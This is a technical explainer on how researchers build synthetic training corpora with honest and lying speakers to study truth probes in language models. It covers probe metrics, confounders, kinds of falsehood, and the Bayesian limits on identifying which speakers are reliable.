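# Synthetic training corpora that mix reliable and unreliable sources

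## Why researchers build training corpora with known liars

A language model is a program that predicts text. To study what these models learn about truth, researchers sometimes train a small one on text they generate themselves, in which some speakers state the facts correctly and others get them wrong according to a rule. Because the researchers write the generator, the program that produces the text, they know whether each sentence is true, who said it and how any error arose. Nobody knows all this about the web pages that large models learn from.

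Large language models are trained on text that mixes true and false statements without labeling them. Yet researchers can often tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement it is reading is true. They build training corpora with known liars to investigate why.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole corpus. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a conspiracy site in the corpus claims that vaccines cause cancer, predicting that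 claim lowers the loss.

Researchers have found evidence inside language models that fits poorly with the classic view that a model favours whichever statement occurs most often, true or not. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes this view. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the conflicting evidence, and also draws the view's practical consequence, that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors.

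### What a probe measures

While a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 such numbers per token at each layer. To look for truth in them, a researcher feeds the model statements with known truth values, records the activations at the last token of each statement (the position from which the model has the whole statement in view) and fits a simple classifier. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard form:

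p = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of those lists over the training statements, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the classifier sets w, which has one weight for each activation in h. The classifier is a linear probe, and w is the truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along w, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

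Researchers grade probes in several ways. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and it misleads when the classes are uneven. On 90 false statements and 10 true ones, a probe that always answers "false" is 90 per cent accurate. F1 guards against this by combining precision P, the share of statements labelled true that are true, with recall R, the share of true statements that the probe labels true. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), and this probe scores 0. AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false". It is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a completely reversed one. These scores cannot be converted into one another. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe scored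 0.65 in accuracy, 0.65 in F1 and 0.71 in AUROC on answers from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model.

Scores are much higher on simple statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") and tested them on claims about the meaning of Spanish words. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish claims correctly. Marks and Tegmark also added a direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while the model labelled false Spanish claims as true or false. This moved the model's output 85 per cent of the way to its output on true claims, which is decent evidence that the model uses the direction and does not merely contain it.

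The pattern also depends on the model's training on text, and the probe does not create it by itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals, and each got an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the same four kinds scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Why real text cannot settle what a probe has found

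A high score shows that the activations contain something that goes together with the labels. In real text a good many things do.

A probe that seems to detect truth may only be detecting probable text, an obvious possibility because the model is trained to predict such text. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement correlates with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, at 0.85 for claims about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. Negation reverses this relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates France the most likely country, so false negated statements tend to be more probable than true ones, and the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89. A probe they trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance where the correlation is negative, so plausibility alone cannot explain how their truth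 probes perform.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This is what we would expect if the early layers represent something like "Paris and France belong together", which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handles negation well. Anyone who had tested only plain statements at layer 6 would have wrongly reported a truth direction.

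Wording can also reveal the label. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little without knowing how well a classifier could do from the text alone, and computes that baseline for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The text-only classifier was near chance on most of them, but its accuracy reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons, so a probe trained and tested there shows almost nothing. The transfer to Spanish holds up well, because the text-only classifier fell to 0.49 while the published probes reached 0.97.

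The problem is worse when a model writes the answers itself, because correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct, using a balanced set in which no feature of the answer alone could help. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a conventional probe fell from an AUROC of 0.77 on the trivia questions it had trained on to 0.54 on questions about obscure entities, while the balanced probe fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The two probes also read different token positions, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Performance also depends on the topic and the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B score above 0.95 within their own domain, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying drops to about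 0.28 on other types of truth.

Careful design deals with these confounders one at a time, but popular belief is much harder to remove. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture the overlap of the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looks for statements where belief and truth differ by collecting false claims that past eras accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. But most people now believe these claims are false, so a probe that tracks current belief would sort them just as well as one that tracks truth. Sturgeon and colleagues add that truth probes may track a related property, such as coherence or the likelihood that a statement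 appears.

A truth label records how the world is, but the model may never have encountered the place a statement names. In that case, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe picks up the researchers' labelling choices rather than what the model has learned. Questions beyond human knowledge have no labels. For these, Burns and colleagues proposed label-free elicitation, which tries to extract what a model knows to be true without human labels, for instance by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. However, nobody can check the answers that such a method gives to these questions.

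### A corpus with two honest speakers and two liars

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) also object that natural text tangles truth with style, topic and frequency, so they instead trained small models on four-token strings of invented facts. Joshi and colleagues had earlier used equations from speakers who interpret the operators differently, some correctly and others incorrectly.

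A small invented example shows why this is useful. The generator holds four fictional countries with their capitals: Avelin (Pell), Borsa (Quint), Cordel (Rusk) and Damar (Stow). A source's reliability is its probability of naming the right capital. Anna and Ben are honest, with a reliability of 0.9, while Carl and Dora are liars, with a reliability of 0.1. When Carl lies, the generator picks one of the three wrong capitals at random each time. Anna's and Ben's occasional errors are also random. When Dora lies, she names the capital of the next country on the list, returning to Avelin after Damar. Her errors are systematic, so anyone who has worked out her rule can predict them.

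| Line | What the model reads | Ground truth | True? | What the generator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna writes that the capital of Avelin is Pell. | Pell | Yes | Honest speaker, correct |
| 2 | Carl writes that the capital of Avelin is Stow. | Pell | No | Random error |
| 3 | Dora writes that the capital of Avelin is Quint. | Pell | No | Next country's capital |
| 4 | Ben writes that the capital of Borsa is Quint. | Quint | Yes | Honest speaker, correct |
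| 5 | Dora writes that the capital of Borsa is Rusk. | Quint | No | Next country's capital |
| 6 | Carl writes that the capital of Avelin is Rusk. | Pell | No | Random error |
| 7 | Anna writes that the capital of Damar is Stow. | Stow | Yes | Honest speaker, correct |
| 8 | Ben writes that the capital of Cordel is Pell. | Rusk | No | Honest speaker, slip |
| 9 | Carl writes that the capital of Cordel is Rusk. | Rusk | Yes | Liar, correct for once |
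| 10 | Dora writes that the capital of Avelin is Quint. | Pell | No | Next country's capital |

The model trains only on the sentences in the second column. Avelin does not exist, so no popular belief about it can influence the model. The researcher also controls how often each answer appears. Five of the ten lines concern Avelin, and the most common answer among them, Quint, is false. In a long corpus where all four speakers contribute equally, the true answer, Pell, would be the most common, making up half of all statements about Avelin. If Dora wrote half the corpus, 51 per cent of those statements would name Quint and 37 per cent would name Pell.

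The last column shows why this design is useful. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates Anna's and Ben's lines from Carl's and Dora's, and takes it for a truth direction. Measured against the ground truth on these ten lines, a probe using that direction has an accuracy of 0.80, an F1 of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.79. On web text, it would pass for a fair but noisy truth detector. Here, lines 8 and 9 show that it tracks who is speaking rather than whether the statement is true, because it classifies Ben's false statement as true and Carl's true statement as false.

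A synthetic corpus is free of a confounder only if researchers design it that way, and they do not always want to. In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, the true answer is also the more frequent one by design, so the experiment cannot show that a model gives an answer because it is true rather than because it is frequent.

One question in research on such corpora is whether a model trained on them forms anything that deserves to be called truth. Next-token training gives the model a reason to keep track of speakers. A model that ignores who is writing can give Pell a probability of only 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 whenever Anna names it. A model that has learned to rely on Anna gives it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, and her errors are too rare to cancel the gain. Joshi and colleagues also propose that models group sources that tend to be truthful and share recognisable features into a truthful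 persona, which would carry over to topics on which the model has never seen a given source. Their evidence from a real model is suggestive but modest. In Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, activations on the question alone predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about 65 per cent. Researchers can change the generator and train again to find out whether such a persona forms, whether a truth direction forms with or without it, and what mix of sources each needs.

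Knowing how a corpus was generated also helps researchers verify what a model has learned from it. Joshi and colleagues concede that it is hard to conclude that a model has robustly learned what truth is without knowing which features it uses to group truthful sources and whether those features are spurious. A researcher who knows the generator can test whether a direction follows the ground truth, the speaker's reliability, the frequency of the answer or Dora's rule. If the corpus doesn't separate some of these, the researcher can write a new one that does.

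## The parts of a synthetic corpus and the kinds of falsehood

A researcher writing a generator decides what the facts are, who states them and how reliably, whether the text shows who is speaking, how often each claim appears, and which claims appear together. The researcher also decides what a source writes when it is wrong. These decisions limit what a model could learn from the corpus, and they vary widely across studies of truth in small models.

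### The world of facts

The world of Joshi and colleagues consists of arithmetic operators, each of which takes two whole numbers and returns a third. Each operator has two interpretations, and the generator randomly picks one to be true. In the corpora for their probing experiment, which have 8 to 20 operators, the true interpretation is x + y + r₁ and the false one is x + y + r₂. The generator picks r₁ and r₂ for each operator from the range 0 to 70. If r₁ is 12 and r₂ is 40, the operator turns 3 and 5 into 20 under the true interpretation and 48 under the false one.

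For a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues wrote stranger operators that work on digits. One joins the first digit of x to the last digit of 2y, so x = 47 and y = 36 give 42. Its false counterpart adds the first digit of y to the first two digits of x + y, which gives 86. They made the true and false interpretations about equally hard to compute, and they list this as a limitation because one of the two may be simpler in real text.

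Arithmetic has rules, so a model that has learned an operator from some pairs of numbers can apply it to new pairs. The world in Ravfogel and colleagues' paper is a lookup table. In the main setting it has 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute, and a model can only memorise these facts because none of them helps to predict another.

Other worlds fall between these two. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use a knowledge graph, a network in which each fact links two entities by a relation. They took the structure of a real graph and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. Facts in such a graph form chains, so some questions can require two facts to answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses problems with worked solutions in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives.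 Each of the main corpora has 5,000 different problems, and a computer algebra program checks the answers.

Several groups use biographies. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) goes further to keep out prior knowledge by building names from random characters and discarding any that occur in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, instead use 4,000 famous people and replace each name with a meaningless alias, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The model needs its earlier knowledge of Cleopatra to use that definition.

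### Sources and how the text marks them

Joshi and colleagues call their sources agents. A truthful agent has a reliability between 0.8 and 1 on each operator, an untruthful one between 0 and 0.2. To write a line of the corpus, the generator picks an agent a, an operator op and two numbers x and y, all uniformly at random, and then computes the result z:

z = opᵀ(x, y) with probability p(a, op), and z = opꟳ(x, y) otherwise

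opᵀ and opꟳ are the true and false interpretations, and p(a, op) is the reliability of agent a on operator op. Each line has the form "a | x op y = z". The generator chooses between the two interpretations separately for each line, so one agent can give both answers to the same question.

The experts of Abreu and colleagues are more consistent in their errors. In the simplest version, all experts have the same coverage c, the share of the graph that each knows correctly. The generator builds each expert's personal graph by going through the full graph and keeping each fact with probability c. Otherwise, it replaces one of the fact's two entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. An expert therefore repeats the same error in every paragraph about that fact, while other experts mostly make different errors because the generator draws each expert's errors independently.

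Designs also differ in how explicitly they identify the writer. In the arithmetic corpus, a single token names the agent, so the model never has to infer the writer from the text. Joshi and colleagues concede that a model trained on real text would have to. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly fine-tune models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appears in the prompt.

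Li and colleagues mark sources by style (newspaper, scientific report, social media or novel) or by spelling. In other corpora, they open each biography with the name of an invented newspaper or with a volume number of one newspaper. Volumes below 1,000 belong to one source and higher volumes to the other, so a model has to compare numbers to tell the sources apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use random six-character strings as tags, because a model would already have learned a meaning for a word such as "Define" in earlier training.

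Some corpora have no mark at all. Abreu's paragraphs don't identify the experts who wrote them. Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus has no speakers, only a latent variable T that determines whether a whole training example is truthful. In Krestnikov's main corpora, correct and incorrect solutions follow the same problem statement, and nothing in that statement shows which kind will follow.

### How often claims appear, and in what company

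In Krestnikov's main corpora, each problem appears exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Further corpora have two or four incorrect solutions for each correct one. Li and colleagues set the balance between two versions of a person's life by adding biographies in a neutral style, m supporting one version and n the other.

Abreu and colleagues also vary what experts write about. They divide the graph into 5,000 areas, and an expert who is right about a share s of an area writes down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 0, experts write about everything equally. At α = 0.8, an expert who is right about 90 per cent of one area and 10 per cent of another writes down 92 per cent of the facts that come up in the first and 28 per cent in the second. Raising α therefore makes true statements more common without making any expert more knowledgeable.

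A change to the sources can accidentally alter frequencies. Joshi and colleagues compare a corpus that has a truthful persona with one that doesn't. In the first, two agents are truthful on every operator and two are untruthful, so the true interpretation accounts for half of the equations on average. In the second, the four agents are truthful on disjoint sets of operators, so at most one is truthful on any given operator. The true interpretation then accounts for at most about 30 per cent of that operator's equations (one agent uses it at a rate of 0.9 and three at 0.1). The corpora therefore differ in how common the truth is as well as in how the agents group together.

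The remaining choice is whether true statements appear together. An example in Ravfogel's corpus has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random. A wrong first attribute therefore means that the second was also drawn at random. If the generator made this choice separately for each attribute, the first would carry no information about the second, and tracking truth would not help the model predict it.

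Each paragraph in Abreu's corpus states one expert's beliefs about one entity. When all experts have the same coverage, an early error gives no information about how reliable the writer is, but it may identify the expert and so which other errors to expect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definition of an alias and the questions about it in separate documents, so a model must connect documents to learn which tag to rely on.

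### Three kinds of falsehood

Let q be a question and g(q) its true answer. A random error is a false answer that the generator draws afresh each time from a set of wrong answers, where q affects only which set is used. If the set has k equally likely members, a model's best prediction gives each a probability of 1/k, for a loss of ln k, even if it predicts with certainty that the answer will be false. Carl picked among three wrong capitals, so the lowest loss on his answers is ln 3, or about 1.10.

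A systematic falsehood is h(q), where h is a fixed rule whose answer always differs from g(q). Dora's lies followed such a rule. A model that has learned h and can determine that the answer will be false can predict that answer with zero loss.

A globally consistent falsehood meets a further condition: all the answers that h gives, to every question in the corpus, could be true together in some alternative world. One way to build such a world is to swap names throughout. Krestnikov does this to 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris shows the difference between the three kinds:

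| Kind of falsehood | City given for the Eiffel Tower on three occasions | Country given for the Eiffel Tower | Country given for that city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris, Paris, Paris | France | France |
| Random error | Lima, Oslo, Cairo | France | Peru, Norway, Egypt |
| Systematic falsehood (the next city on a fixed list) | Prague, Prague, Prague | France | Czech Republic |
| Globally consistent falsehood | Tokyo, Tokyo, Tokyo | Japan | Japan |

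In the systematic case, the falsehood is completely predictable, but it conflicts with the statement of which country the tower is in. The global substitution removes this conflict, but some sentences in the resulting false world are true. For example, the substitution turns "Paris is the capital of France" into "Tokyo is the capital of Japan".

To keep such a world consistent, the substitution has to be one-to-one. If two cities both become Tokyo, their histories conflict. Names can also carry information, such as whom a city was named after. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which builds parallel corpora to separate reasoning from remembered facts, renames entities so that the city standing in for Vancouver is still named after the person standing in for George Vancouver.

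Krestnikov uses the word "coherent" both for the Wikipedia substitution and for false rules in mathematics, but these are different kinds of falsehood. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. The coherent rule replaces a(b + c) = ab + ac with a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 every time. This rule is systematic, but it does not define a consistent alternative arithmetic, because it makes 3(2 + 5) equal to 11 and 3(5 + 2) equal to 17, although 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 are the same number. A model would encounter the contradiction only if the corpus contained problems that expose it.

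### False answers that a model may or may not be able to predict

Whether a false answer is predictable depends on the model as well as the generator. Krestnikov built several corpora to explore this. In one, the false result of a multiplication a × b is a × b + T[s], where T is a fixed table of ten offsets and s, the selector, is the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, if the selector for 14 × 6 is the last digit of 14 and T[4] is 7, the false answer is always 84 + 7 = 91.

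Harder versions add two or three last digits and use the last digit of the sum as the selector. For 14 and 6, the last digits add up to 10, so the selector is 0, and if T[0] is −3, the false answer is 81. Another version computes the selector from all the numbers in the problem. A different version chooses the false answer with a hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model cannot compute it for a new problem.

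All of these falsehoods count as systematic because the problem determines the answer. But a model that hasn't learned the selector can't distinguish them from random errors, except on problems it has memorised. A researcher who writes a rule into the generator therefore still has to check whether the model has learned that rule.

Falsehoods also vary in how predictable they are. Some of Krestnikov's corpora have up to ten false rules for each type of problem, and the generator picks one at random for each problem. Even a model that has learned every rule cannot predict which one the generator will pick. That leaves up to ten possible false answers and a loss of up to ln 10, or about 2.30, on the false answer as a whole.

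### Six designs compared

Some models in the table start from random weights and train only on the synthetic corpus. Others are fine-tuned, meaning that researchers continue training a model that has already trained on a lot of ordinary text. Width is the number of activations per token in each layer.

| Design | World | Source marking | Kind of falsehood | Model size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
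| Joshi and colleagues | Operators on two whole numbers | One name token per agent | Systematic: a second formula for each operator | 4 layers, width 128 | From scratch |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Subject and attribute pairs | None | Random | 1 to 3 layers, width 256 in the main setting | From scratch |
| Krestnikov | Mathematical problems; Wikipedia paragraphs | None | Random, systematic (including selector rules) and globally consistent | 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters | From scratch |
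| Abreu and colleagues | Knowledge graph with fictional names | None | Random across experts, fixed for each expert | GPT-2; Llama 3.2 1B for two-step questions | Fine-tuned |
| Li and colleagues | Biographies of invented people | Style, spelling, newspaper name or volume number | One fixed rival biography per person | LLaMA-2-7B in the main experiments | Fine-tuned |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Famous people under aliases | Random six-character tag | One fixed wrong identity per alias | Pythia-2.8B; a 70-million-parameter design for a number game | Fine-tuned; the number game from scratch |

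The falsehoods in the last two rows don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. A person's rival biography stays the same, so a model can memorise it, but no rule predicts the rival biography of somebody new. The same goes for an alias that the corpus defines as the wrong person. The general pattern a model can learn is that one tag or style goes with claims that the rest of the corpus contradicts.

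Training from scratch ensures that a model learns about the world and its sources only from the generator. A fine-tuned model also keeps what it learned in pretraining, so it may already give newspapers more weight than novels. This bias complicates some experiments, but Li and colleagues studied it directly in their first ones. Fictional names prevent the model from using prior knowledge of the facts, but they don't remove this kind of bias. Fine-tuning does let researchers use fluent English and much larger models without paying to train them from scratch.

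### What "true" means in each design

In some designs, "true" is just a name for one of two rules. Joshi and colleagues choose the true interpretation of an operator at random, and in their probing corpus with a persona both interpretations are equally common on average. In their experiment on unseen operators, only three agents use the fourth operator in training. Two of them are truthful in the version with a persona, so the true interpretation accounts for about 63 per cent of that operator's equations. *Where Knowledge Collides* likewise designates one biography of each of its 2,000 people as ground truth and gives 1,000 of them a second one that contradicts it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, call neither version of a person's biography true and ask only which one the model prefers.

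In Ravfogel's corpus, the true attribute is the most frequent one. At ρ = 0.99 with 512 attributes, it is about 50,000 times as common as any particular wrong one. In Abreu's corpus, a fact is true if the original graph contains it, even if most experts get it wrong. At a coverage of 0.2, each expert is wrong about 80 per cent of the facts, but with many experts the errors scatter over many entities, so the true answer is usually still the most common single answer.

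Krestnikov's correct solutions are correct by the rules of ordinary mathematics, a standard outside the corpus. The main corpora contain one incorrect solution for every correct one, so the two can't be told apart by frequency. The correct solutions all follow the same rules, which distinguishes them from the incorrect ones when the errors are random, but not when the errors follow a false rule. Mallen and colleagues also use an outside standard, since their models learn to give wrong answers in Bob's presence to questions that have real answers.

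Krasheninnikov and colleagues count a definition as true if it agrees with other documents in the corpus. "xyz is Cleopatra" is true if the answer elsewhere to a question about what xyz did is "Queen", and false if the answers about xyz fit someone else. A false definition contradicts only the rest of the corpus, because "xyz" has no meaning outside it.

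## What an ideal learner could infer about truth

An ideal learner knows how the corpus was generated, but not the facts or which sources are reliable. It has unlimited memory and computing power, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given the same starting assumptions, no model could predict the corpus better on average, so researchers can measure trained models against it. If this learner can't infer from the corpus which statements are true, a trained model can only identify them with help from elsewhere, such as earlier training or a bias in how networks learn.

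### The posterior that a speaker is reliable

Treat the corpus as a mixture of two camps. A share π of the speakers are reliable and state the true answer with probability a, while the others do so with probability b. For now, suppose the learner also knows the facts, so it can tell which statements are true. If a speaker has made k true and m false statements, each independent of the others, the odds that the speaker is reliable are:

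odds = π / (1 − π) × (a / b)^k × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^m

The posterior probability that the speaker is reliable is r = odds / (1 + odds). The speaker's next statement is true with probability ra + (1 − r)b. With π = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, each true statement multiplies the odds by 9 and each false one divides them by 9.

| Statements so far | Probability that the speaker is reliable | Probability that the next statement is true |
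|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One true | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two true | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| One true, one false | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One false | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.9, because even a reliable speaker is wrong one time in ten. After a single false statement, the learner assigns probability 0.82 to the next statement also being false. A perfect predictor of this corpus would therefore continue an unreliable speaker's text with more false statements.

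This calculation matters most for new or unnamed speakers. When the text names Anna and the learner has seen a thousand of her statements, it has almost nothing left to infer about her. In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, which names no speakers, one statement is nearly enough to tell whether an example is truthful. The first attribute in an untruthful example is correct only once in 512 times, so a model can use that attribute to lower its loss on the second.

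On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and each statement adds or subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, looked for such a sum in models with only 4,051 parameters. In their sequences, which are unrelated to truth, a variable with two values influences two other tokens, each of which matches it with probability p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context). The correct log-odds for the variable are λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) after one token, 2λ after two that agree and 0 after two that disagree.

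The trained models came close to these values. When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activations along the direction that encoded the model's estimate, the predictions for the other tokens shifted by about as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. But in a context where training had never required the model to predict the variable from both tokens, the log-odds fell short of 2λ. So a tiny transformer can approximate the ideal calculation, at least when it has no more than two pieces of evidence to add up.

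### Swapping true and false

The learner in the table knew the facts, but a real corpus only records that Anna answered "A". Suppose every question has two possible answers. For each question, the learner now has to work out the true answer g, and for each speaker the reliability p. The probability of the whole corpus is a product with one factor per statement:

factor = p if the statement gives the answer g, and 1 − p if it gives the other answer

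A mirror world swaps the true and false answers to every question and replaces every reliability p with 1 − p. A statement that was true contributed p to the corpus's probability. In the mirror world it is false and its speaker has reliability 1 − p, so it contributes 1 − (1 − p) = p. A statement that was false contributed 1 − p, and in the mirror world it is true and contributes its speaker's new reliability, also 1 − p. No factor changes, so the two worlds give the corpus the same probability.

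By Bayes' rule, reading the corpus does not change the odds between a world and its mirror image. A learner that starts with no preference between the two will still assign a probability of exactly 0.5 to Anna being honest after a billion statements.

The learner can still find out a lot from who agrees with whom. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, rescale reliability to θ = 2p − 1, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.1 becomes −0.8. If the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, the correlation C between speakers i and j is θᵢθⱼ. This is 0.64 within a camp and −0.64 across camps. With a third speaker k, the learner can work out

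θₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ / Cᵢⱼ

which here is 0.64. So θₖ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and speaker k is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The correlations also show who belongs with whom. All that is missing is a single sign for the whole corpus. Two speakers would not be enough even for this, because a correlation of 0.64 fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 as well as 1 and 0.82.

Without names, the learner needs several statements that it knows come from the same speaker. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) proves that 2m − 1 draws per group are enough to determine a mixture of m components, whatever the components look like. Three statements per passage are therefore enough for two camps. With only one statement per passage, the learner in the example would see each answer half the time and could not detect the camps.

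The sizes of the camps don't show which one is right either. If 70 speakers belong to one camp and 30 to the other, the corpus could come from 70 honest speakers and 30 liars or from 30 honest speakers and 70 liars. The learner makes the same predictions in both cases. If a new speaker has sided once with the larger camp, the speaker's next statement will do so again with probability 0.86. For the smaller camp, the probability is 0.74. Next-token training therefore doesn't reward a model for working out which camp is right.

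In the probing corpus of Joshi and colleagues, which has two truthful and two untruthful agents, the generator draws both interpretations of an operator in the same way, and the reliabilities of the two pairs mirror each other. An ideal learner could sort the four agents into two pairs, but could not tell which pair the generator labels truthful.

### The same problem in older statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the correct entry. In their model, each item has a hidden true class, and each rater has a table of probabilities for giving each possible answer to each true class. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical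 Ratings*, write the probability of all the ratings as

∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of items in class k, yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on item i, and θ(j, k, y) is the probability that rater j answers y when the true class is k. The EM algorithm uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be true, then uses those estimates to recalculate the error rates, and repeats. Swapping the class labels throughout the model gives an equally good fit, so the starting point determines which version the algorithm reaches.

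With more than two classes, there are more ways to relabel them. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, prove that the answers of pairs of raters are enough to recover each rater's table, provided that for every class some rater almost never confuses other classes with it. But their guarantee holds only up to a permutation of the classes. For example, the method can find three kinds of patient and how each doctor describes each kind, but not which kind is ill.

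If the learner knows how reliable each speaker is, the best way to combine their answers is a weighted vote, as Bonald and Combes show. Each speaker's weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the speaker is right. A speaker who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 10 per cent of the time gets −2.2, so a consistent liar is as useful as an honest speaker. With five speakers of each kind, a simple majority vote is right half the time and the weighted vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the learner has chosen the mirror world, and so mistaken the liars for the honest speakers and vice versa, the weighted vote is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

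Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases and websites call the task truth discovery. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe the general principle that a source that often provides true information gets a high weight, and a claim supported by high-weight sources counts as true. This is circular, and most methods start by giving every source the same weight, so the majority may determine which sources end up with high weights. In one application that the survey describes, 62 per cent of the true answers were each produced by only one or two of 18 systems.

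Outside knowledge can easily slip into this reasoning. The survey illustrates truth discovery with three sources that disagree about the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and only Source 2 gives Hawaii, yet the table lists Hawaii as the result of truth discovery. For George Washington, it lists Virginia, which Sources 1 and 2 support against Source 3. But agreement alone can't distinguish Source 2 from Source 3, since each matches the majority on four of the five questions that have one. A method that used only agreement among the sources and chose Virginia for Washington would have to choose Kenya for Obama. Hawaii seems the obvious result because the reader already knows where Obama was born.

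### Assumptions that could settle it

Researchers usually break the tie by assuming that most sources are reliable. Bonald and Combes require at least three informative workers and a positive sum of all the θ values. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (2016) assumes an average reliability above one half, and *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several papers that require the average to exceed one half by a fixed margin. In the example, half the speakers have a reliability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so the average is exactly 0.5 and the assumption doesn't help. A learner that assumes most speakers are reliable would pick the right camp if there were 60 reliable and 40 unreliable speakers, but if those numbers were swapped, it would pick the wrong one and couldn't detect the mistake from the corpus.

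A narrow majority is also hard to use. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016), also by Bonald and Combes, requires an average error rate below 1/2 − 1/n for n sources. Among 100 speakers of the kind in the example, 52 reliable ones would meet this condition and 51 would not. In their other paper, they prove a lower bound on the number of questions needed. One term in this bound grows with the inverse square of the sum of the θ values, so halving the sum quadruples that term.

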